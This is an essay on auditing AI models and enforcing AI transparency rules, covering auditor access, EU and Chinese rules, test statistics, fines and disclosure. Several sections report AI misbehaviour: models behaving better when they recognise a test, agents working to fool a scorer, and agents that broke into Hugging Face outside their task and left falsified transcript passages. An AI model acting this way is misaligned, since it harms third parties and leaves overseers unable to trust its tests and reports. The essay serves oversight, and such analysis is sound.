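The table shows what auditors can learn from each kind of access, and what they still can't tell.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs in the tests | Rare failures, and whether the model or a filter refused a request |
| Written reasoning | Some signs of cheating, or of the model noticing a test | Influences that the model did not write down |
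| Activations and weights | Abilities that safeguards hide, and how easily someone could remove the safeguards | A full explanation of the behaviour |
| Staff and records | What the company knew, decided and did | Anything that staff didn't record or won't disclose |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. With outputs alone, they have to guess which of the many possible inputs to test, and they miss failures that ordinary questions don't trigger. They also can't study the model separately from its filters, which matters if someone might steal the weights and run the model without those filters. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

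An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Software can use gradients to search for prompts that make the model fail, which is much more efficient than trying prompts at random. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would almost never think of them. An auditor can also fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a little fine-tuning brings back an ability that the developer said it had removed, the model probably had that ability all along.

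The case for giving auditors a model's weights now depends more on the stronger attacks and fine-tuning that the weights allow than on understanding the model's mechanisms. Casper and colleagues hoped that auditors who understood those mechanisms could find evidence that a failure would not occur. For example, if a classifier couldn't tell a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. But another classifier might succeed where the first one failed, and leading interpretability teams no longer make full explanation their main goal.

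*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends tests of outputs, which work on any model and are easy to repeat, with less risk of leaking secrets. The paper argues that every audit should include at least the access these tests need, and leaves open when auditors need more. That is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, since a necessary minimum may still be too little. An auditor can tell from outputs alone whether a hiring tool scores men and women differently on matched applications, but outputs are much weaker evidence that a model *cannot* help with a cyberattack.

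A company's staff and records can reveal problems that the model's outputs and weights would not. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used training datasets that found child-abuse material which earlier users had overlooked. Auditors who see the company's own test results can also spend their time on what it didn't test.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or methods. Casper and colleagues suggest software that lets auditors run their own analyses on the weights without copying them, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. The software would have to be designed carefully, because some internal readings could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Other industries already manage similar risks. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 people from about 80 countries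 to inspect nuclear facilities. AI companies also regularly recruit one another's researchers, who may pass on more know-how than an auditor would.

### The EU's terms for outside evaluators

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, evaluators of models with systemic risk should get much of this access. This includes activations, gradients and the model's written reasoning where appropriate, according to the text published online by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Evaluators should also be able to test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which shows what somebody could do after getting around the other safeguards. They should have relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power, engineering help and enough time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

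Developers that sign the code must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The second is when an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, though developers must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Developers also have a lot of room to decide how much an evaluator sees, because the code uses words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate".

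The code also forbids developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's test runs without permission. Otherwise, a developer could collect the questions and train its next model to pass the test.

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

Under the law's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from the developer. It can do so to check whether the developer is complying with the law, if the documents it requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards. A request for access must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for refusing.

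Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface, which lets outside software send requests to the model, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

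In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) warned that limited access affects both the rigour of an evaluation and people's confidence in it. The final rules answer much of that concern, but they require the access to suit the evaluation's purpose. So the Commission could easily justify asking for weights to find out whether a model has a hidden ability, but not to check whether a developer published its summary of training data. This power suits opaque models because the Commission can order a developer to open its model for testing even when nobody can explain how the model works.

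### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets numerical limits for a model's training data and outputs. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. The figures in the table come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

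| What assessors check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data is acceptable, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% |
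| Training data is acceptable, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% |

Only one of these pass marks, the 90% for answers, is in the standard's main requirements. The others are in an appendix of reference methods, along with the sizes of the question banks and samples. People check one sample of 1,000 answers and software checks another. Companies must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

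This performance rule shows that a government can regulate generative models without specifying anything about their weights. The limit on refusals is sensible, because a model that refused every question would otherwise pass. The questions that the model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't simply block sensitive subjects.

The 90% pass mark is less demanding than it looks, since a model could pass with a listed risk in 100 of 1,000 answers. The rate in ordinary conversations need not be that high, because the questions concentrate on risky subjects and the test measures the model's output before any filter. A bigger problem is that a model can pass overall while failing completely on one risk. For example, the bank needs only 20 questions about privacy, so a random 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about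 10 of them, and a model could fail all 10 and still score 99%.

The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retest it. If a company used the same questions for the official assessment, a high score would be weak evidence of how the model handles new questions. Monthly updates to the banks should help. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly. In a separate summary, CSET links the standards to the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Another government could use the same method with a different list of risks.

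### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor tests the scam claim with 1,000 requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting no failures in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, the auditor looks for the *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

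This value, about 0.3%, is called the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 1,000 tests would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the bound after a clean run.

The true failure rate might be zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. They are therefore not enough to establish the developer's claim of a rate below 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 clean tests. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million would take about 3 million. If one of the original 1,000 tests had failed, the upper bound would have been about 0.47% instead of 0.3%.

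The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each test is independent of the others.
- The tests are a random sample of the requests that the claim covers.
- The auditor recognises every failure.
- The model stays the same.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in real use.

Auditors can easily break the first assumption without noticing. If they write 50 requests and reword each one 20 times, and the rewording never changes the outcome, they have only 50 tests, and the upper bound is 5.8%. An imperfect scorer raises the bound less. If it misses one failure in five, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%.

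The second assumption fails when somebody is trying to make the model misbehave. Fraudsters choose their requests deliberately and keep the wording that works. A random sample can provide a good estimate of how often ordinary users will see a failure, but an auditor needs to attack the model to find out how hard it is to cause one. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black box will behave.

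### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it detects a test violates the assumption that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and more tests of the same kind won't fix the problem. Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's tests and always behaves well in those. Of 1,000 clean results, only 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million conversations. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about real use. The auditor usually doesn't know which of these cases applies.

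Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. It misbehaved only after researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. If it had been behaving well for that reason, it could have passed another 100,000 tests too. An outsider who could see only the model's outputs could not have run the suppression experiment.

An auditor also can't assume that a model will respond only to the test it is given, because the model may adapt to one that it wrongly believes exists. In OpenAI's July 2026 test of hacking skills, agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached each answer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents put a great deal of work into fooling this scorer, although their belief was mistaken.

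Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use, for example by replaying real conversations with personal details removed. They can also compare test results with a sample of what the model does after release. A much higher failure rate in real use would suggest that the tests were unrepresentative or that the model had recognised them as tests.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

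Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and auditors can search this reasoning for signs that a model has noticed a test. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating, and it helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Such a checklist is useful, but it depends on the developer's honesty.

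A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it one time in four. At that rate, a reader would miss most individual cases, but if each case had an independent 25% chance of a mention, a reader who saw ten would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. Written reasoning is therefore better for detecting a habit than for explaining a single decision, though it won't reveal a habit if the model consistently leaves out that kind of influence.

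The 2026 incident at OpenAI shows that models can still be very open about serious misconduct. METR quotes and paraphrases agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. An auditor has good reason to investigate when a model writes that it is cheating, but learns much less when it writes nothing of the kind. The auditor should also ask whether the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, because that could teach a model to stop writing about its misconduct while continuing it.

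### Testing again after a change

An audit result applies to the version the auditor tested. A new filter, a new tool or different instructions can change what users get, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. An auditor therefore can't count 1,000 clean tests of the old version and 1,000 of the new one as 2,000 tests of the same model.

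Repeating a full audit after every update would be expensive. A developer could instead rerun a small fixed set of tests after each update, and pay for a new audit when the results change or the update is major. The set would also need some new questions each time, in case the developer had trained the model on the old ones. China's standard requires companies to have a procedure for a new in-house safety assessment after every "important" update, but a company may have an interest in calling an update unimportant.

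The EU code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models has a comparable weakness. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of its general and dangerous abilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that is likely to increase the risk materially. A lower score on an ability test gives some reassurance about what a model can do, but not about what it tends to do. GPT-4o needed no new abilities to become hostile after training on insecure code. Under the code, developers should leave a safety margin for what they don't know, but a developer that has looked less closely may still find it easier to use the exception.

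### Six days at OpenAI

Auditors sometimes have to use records to reconstruct what a model did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

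About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one unreleased model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators also checked how complete the records were, as any auditor who depends on a company's files should. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the records covered only a little over 90% of what agents had done on the message board.

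OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A search like that can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of nearly 1,200, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

Other limits remained:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.
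- **The model.** The investigators couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other circumstances.
- **False records.** The falsified passages that they found in some transcripts were all small and obvious, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones.
- **Reading.** Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the analysis.

The use of AI to analyze transcripts will affect many future audits. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They say they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI. An auditor in the same position could have another company's model repeat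 the analysis, and have people read a random sample of transcripts in full.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has said that investigators conducting a fuller inquiry should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. To go deeper, they could retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Investigators can learn from records what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but they need experiments like this to find out why training produced such agents.

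### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It also allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the report notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions.

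METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its findings. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but refusing a fee does not make an auditor independent if it needs the company's permission to return, because it still has a reason to be tactful.

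The EU's code leaves much of this problem unsolved, since the developer appoints the outside evaluators and supplies their access and computing power. The code does set standards for expertise, which members of an evaluation team might meet by having a doctorate or recognised publications in the field, having designed a widely used test, or having three years of relevant work experience. Outside evaluators must also protect confidential information and have proper security.

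When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, it chooses the experts itself, so they don't need the developer's goodwill. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object if they give reasons. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban on experts with such links might exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because much of the relevant experience comes from working for or with developers.

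The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring the evaluators that developers choose. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A score could make it harder for a developer to pick a friendly but weak evaluator, if the AI Office gives less weight to results from low-scoring evaluators.

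Giving outside evaluators more access can make it harder for them to stay independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, announces a January workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get much the same access as employees for an extended period. These evaluators could see unreleased models, incident records and internal systems that a visitor might never learn about. But an evaluator who spends a year in a developer's office may come to share its assumptions, or hope for a job there. The AI Office is therefore asking about rotating evaluators and cooling-off periods. It is also asking what evaluators should be free to publish, how long a developer may delay a report, and whether the report should disclose when redactions affect its conclusions.

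## Checking compliance and measuring effect

An audit report or a data summary does little good unless somebody acts on it. Suppose a developer posts a summary stating that it licensed every news article in its training data. A regulator can see within minutes that the summary is on the website and has no empty fields. To find out whether the summary is true, the regulator has to check contracts and payment records, and perhaps search the data. Even a true summary may leave publishers no better off if nobody uses it or if the developer would have bought the licences anyway.

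| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company disclose? | The document, its date and its required fields | The company's assurance that it complies |
| Is the disclosure true? | Contracts, logs, the data itself, repeated tests, staff | A complete and well-written document |
| Did it change anything? | What developers and users did before and after, compared with a group that the rule doesn't cover | The number of documents or page views |

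### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the developers' duties. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission has not named the companies.

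Many of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had already found that many developers published few details or none. Some may have had only older models, which have a later deadline, but the gaps still suggest that compliance was patchy in the year when the duties applied without fines.

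Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties under Article 55. Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

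Some leading developers got no request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

A developer can answer all of these questions from its records and by asking its staff. As Virkkunen described the requests, developers did not have to explain why a model gives a particular answer, or hand over weights or activations. Most of the questions concern security, outside checks and follow-up, so they would be familiar to a bank inspector.

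### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

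According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

A developer can answer the question about monitoring with test results, even though that question comes closest to the models' internals. It could plant 200 rule-breaking actions in an old model's work and 200 in a new model's, then count how many its monitor catches. If the monitor caught 180 in the old model's work and 120 in the new one's, its detection rate would fall from 90% to 60%. The regulator could act on that drop without knowing what caused it.

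By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether the Act applies matters a great deal for the attack on Hugging Face, since most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model.

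### From a question to a fine

The Commission can escalate a case through several steps:

1. **Talks.** The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice".
2. **A formal request.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.
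3. **A second request.** If the developer doesn't reply to the first, the Commission can ask again and then fine it for not answering, Euractiv explains.
4. **Evaluation or corrective measures.** The Commission can test the model, or ask the developer to reduce a risk.
5. **Formal proceedings.** The Commission sends its preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to respond.
6. **A decision.** The Commission fines the developer or closes the case.

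The Commission doesn't have to take every step in order. Under the procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute has posted online, it can investigate before it opens proceedings. In an urgent case, it can also impose interim measures before opening proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach. It can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or misleading information.

A developer can also be fined for its answers, separately from any fine for the conduct they describe. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A company that replies through its lawyers remains responsible for what they write.

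A direct question is much more useful than a general duty to publish. A public summary that mentions "publicly available text" may be too vague to be false. But if the Commission asks whether a developer trained on a named collection of pirated books, the developer must give an answer that somebody can check. If it answers "no" but its download logs show otherwise, the Commission can penalise the false answer without first deciding whether the training infringed copyright.

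### Whistleblowers and complaints

A company's own employees are most likely to know that its disclosure is false. For example, a data engineer may remember downloading a dataset that the company's public summary of its training data omits, although no test of the finished model would reveal the omission.

The AI Office opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it anonymously. The office can send them follow-up questions through the system without learning who they are. But EU law did not protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

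Even reluctant witnesses can make detection likely if there are enough of them. If 20 employees know about a false statement and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice their decisions won't be independent, because colleagues who have the same manager or own company stock may all stay silent for the same reason. Better protection for employees who report could still raise the chance of detection at little cost to the regulator.

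People outside the company have two other channels, and neither is anonymous. Anyone using the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the suspected breach in detail. Companies that build products on another developer's model can send a signed form through the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. A start-up might use it if its supplier refused to provide the technical information that the Act requires. The start-up would have to accuse a supplier it depends on, so a low number of complaints wouldn't prove that customers are satisfied. If a downstream company's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case.

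### The expected cost of breaking the rule

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

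California's AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries, sets no penalty of its own. Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can impose a much smaller penalty, up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. A missing summary might cost a developer $2,500 if it counted as one violation, or up to $912,500 a year if each day counted separately.

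A company that considers breaking a rule will also think about its chance of getting caught. A simple estimate is

expected fine = chance that the regulator detects and punishes the breach × size of the fine

| Fine | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million, the EU maximum in the example | €3 million | €30 million | €150 million |
| €30 million, a tenth of that maximum | €300,000 | €3 million | €15 million |
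| $912,500, a year of daily violations in California | $9,125 | $91,250 | $456,250 |
| $2,500, a single violation in California | $25 | $250 | $1,250 |

If complying costs the company €5 million, a €300 million fine outweighs the saving once the chance of punishment exceeds 1.7%. For a €30 million fine, the chance has to exceed 17%. The maximum fine in a statute is therefore a poor measure of deterrence by itself, and a regulator with a high maximum still needs inspectors. This estimate probably understates compliance, because companies also fear bad publicity and lost customers, and many managers obey the law without doing the calculation.

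The AI Office has few evaluation staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, about one for each company that received a request in August. The office can also hire outside experts. How likely developers think they are to get caught will depend partly on these early cases. Before enforcement began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the office's choices in its first months would determine whether developers treated the code of practice as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture".

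### When honesty costs more than a fine

A truthful disclosure can also give somebody else grounds to sue. Suppose a developer with a turnover of 10 billion trained its model on unlicensed books, and a copyright suit over them would cost it 200 million. If disclosing the books raises the chance of such a suit from 5% to 15%, honesty costs the developer an extra 20 million on average. (The currency makes little difference to the comparison.)

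In California, a single $2,500 penalty wouldn't persuade a developer to disclose, even if the state were certain to impose it. The EU's maximum fine of €300 million would make disclosure the cheaper choice if the chance of punishment were above about 7%. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers may rationally choose to break a transparency law rather than expose themselves to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law.

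Private lawsuits do little to enforce California's AB 2013. Shen and colleagues explain that somebody who sues over a breach must have lost money because the developer failed to disclose the required information. A novelist may have lost money because the developer copied a book, but the failure to disclose didn't cause that loss. The novelist also can't collect the civil penalty and can ask only for a court order or for money back. Suing for copyright infringement makes more sense, though it would be easier with the information the developer withheld.

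Lawmakers could reduce the risk to developers through tiered access, giving the details only to a regulator. But authors need to see the details themselves to enforce their rights, so a law meant to help them do that needs a penalty comparable to the cost of a copyright suit.

AB 2013 is also hard to enforce because it doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency or set a standard format or location for the summaries. California's attorney general can sue, but an official first has to search each developer's website and decide whether a few vague sentences count as a "high-level summary". Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, are easier for the state to police because they must join a public registry, and its privacy agency has taken action against brokers that failed to register. A similar list of AI developers would make a missing summary much easier to spot.

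### The warning from nutrition labels

Supporters of AI transparency often compare a data summary to a nutrition label. Shen and colleagues examined how well American food labels work, drawing on research by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed standard labels in 1973. In 1994, it tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content.

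The FDA and the Department of Agriculture gave up verifying labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, although there were hundreds of thousands of claims on packaging. Consumers can't sue under federal law, so much of the policing falls to competitors and state courts. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over misleading claims about a pomegranate product while federal officials were investigating POM's own health claims.

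Almost every packet carried a label, so a regulator that checked only for a label would have recorded near-perfect compliance. But these figures don't show that half of today's labels are wrong, because the sample is more than 30 years old and the result concerns two vitamins. Both vitamins break down in storage, so some of the errors were probably innocent. The count of injunctions also leaves out any warning letters the FDA sent.

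Some AI disclosures are harder to verify than food labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but testing a finished model can't show whether people consented to the use of their data or how much the developer paid its data workers. However, there are far fewer large AI developers than food products, so a regulator could realistically examine every developer of the most advanced models once a year, while the FDA couldn't examine every food product that often.

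### Spot checks on developers' statements

An inspector can check a developer without verifying every line it writes. If a file contains 20 factual statements and three are false, an inspector who properly checks five at random has a 60% chance of finding at least one falsehood, and one who checks ten has an 89% chance. The developer must not know in advance which statements the inspector will pick, or it will take care only with those.

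Inspectors can test many statements against records that the developer created for another purpose. Take the estimate of training compute, which determines whether the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵, but its invoices show that it rented 10,000 chips for 60 days to train the model. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and reached 40% of that on average, the total is

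10,000 × 5.184 million seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

This is more than twice the reported figure. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as chips that sat idle or ran other experiments, but it would have to produce the logs, and the inspector would not need to examine the model at any point.

Checking that a developer's list of training datasets is complete is much harder than checking the datasets on it. Shen and colleagues point out that researchers can test whether a model trained on a particular text, but only if they know which text to look for. An inspector can ask for proof that the developer licensed the ten datasets on its list and still not know about an eleventh. Storage records, purchase orders and interviews with engineers are more likely to reveal it.

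Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have written an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, it calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, because the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Random checks would make good use of a small staff, because every developer would have to prepare for one.

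### How disclosure changes behaviour

Accurate disclosure can still make no difference. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 policies that required organisations to publish specific facts. According to Shen and colleagues, the book found that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. A policy works when people act on the information and companies then change their conduct as lawmakers intended.

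Some users drop out at each step between the publication of a safety summary and a switch to a safer product. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users read the summary, 20% of those readers understand it and care, and 25% of that group switch. Only 0.5% of all users have then switched, and the developer may not notice. Among business customers the figures might be 80%, 50% and 50%, so 20% switch. These percentages are invented, but they fit the finding of Stanford's transparency index that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose much more.

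Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that most people find the volume of required information neither understandable nor useful. American home loans, for example, come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. Their argument is strong against long documents for consumers but weaker against a file for a regulator, a hospital's technical staff or a journalist, who have the time and a reason to read it.

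Readers also need an alternative. If every good model has learned from most of the public internet, a user who objects to that has no other good model to switch to. Companies may also respond in ways that lawmakers didn't want. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. People with a sesame allergy then had fewer foods they could safely buy. An AI developer can similarly declare that its data "may" contain copyrighted or personal material, whether or not it has checked.

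Disclosure can also change a company's behaviour even if nobody outside reads the document. A manager who has to sign a statement about the security of a model's weights may ask for the first time who can copy them. Coglianese and Lazer had this effect in mind when they classed some disclosure rules as management rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection doesn't apply to this effect, but a regulator can detect it only by comparing the company's practices before and after the requirement.

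Recent evidence on AI covers parts of this chain. The experiments on AI labels tested how readers react, not whether developers change anything. xAI published a summary of its training data because of AB 2013, but the summary can't show whether the company now collects data differently. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic directly about changes in practice. Even a detailed answer won't isolate the effect of disclosure, because a company whose agents have hacked other firms has other reasons to improve its security.

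### Indicators and baselines

To estimate what a rule achieved, a regulator needs to know what would have happened without it. The EU's deadlines allow a rough comparison, because models released since August 2025 already need documents, while older ones have until August 2027. Suppose the share of required facts covered in developers' documents rose from 40% to 70% for the newer models, and from 40% to 50% for the older models, which the duty didn't yet cover. The rule's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 20 percentage points. This would be suggestive evidence at best, because developers may pay more attention to new models anyway and there are few companies to compare.

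The table proposes six indicators. For each, a regulator should record a starting value before it tries to claim an improvement.

| Indicator | Baseline | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of required documents published on time | August 2025 to August 2026, before fines were possible | A document can be punctual and empty |
| Share of randomly chosen statements that inspectors confirm | The first round of spot checks | Developers may write statements too vague to be wrong |
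| Share of business customers that changed supplier or added a safeguard because of a disclosure | A survey of the same customers each year | Customers may exaggerate how much they read |
| Share of outside evaluators' recommendations that developers carried out within six months | Developers' replies to the August 2026 requests | Evaluators may recommend only easy changes |
| Median time from finding a serious fault to fixing it | Developers' incident files for the past year | A developer may record the discovery late |
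| Share of people who challenge a high-risk decision after an explanation and get it changed | 2027, before the new duties begin that December | The share also rises if deployers make more mistakes |

The baseline for high-risk decisions is the most urgent, because nobody can collect it once the duties begin. An authority could start now by asking a sample of employers and lenders how many rejected applicants requested reasons, what response they received, and how many decisions changed as a result.

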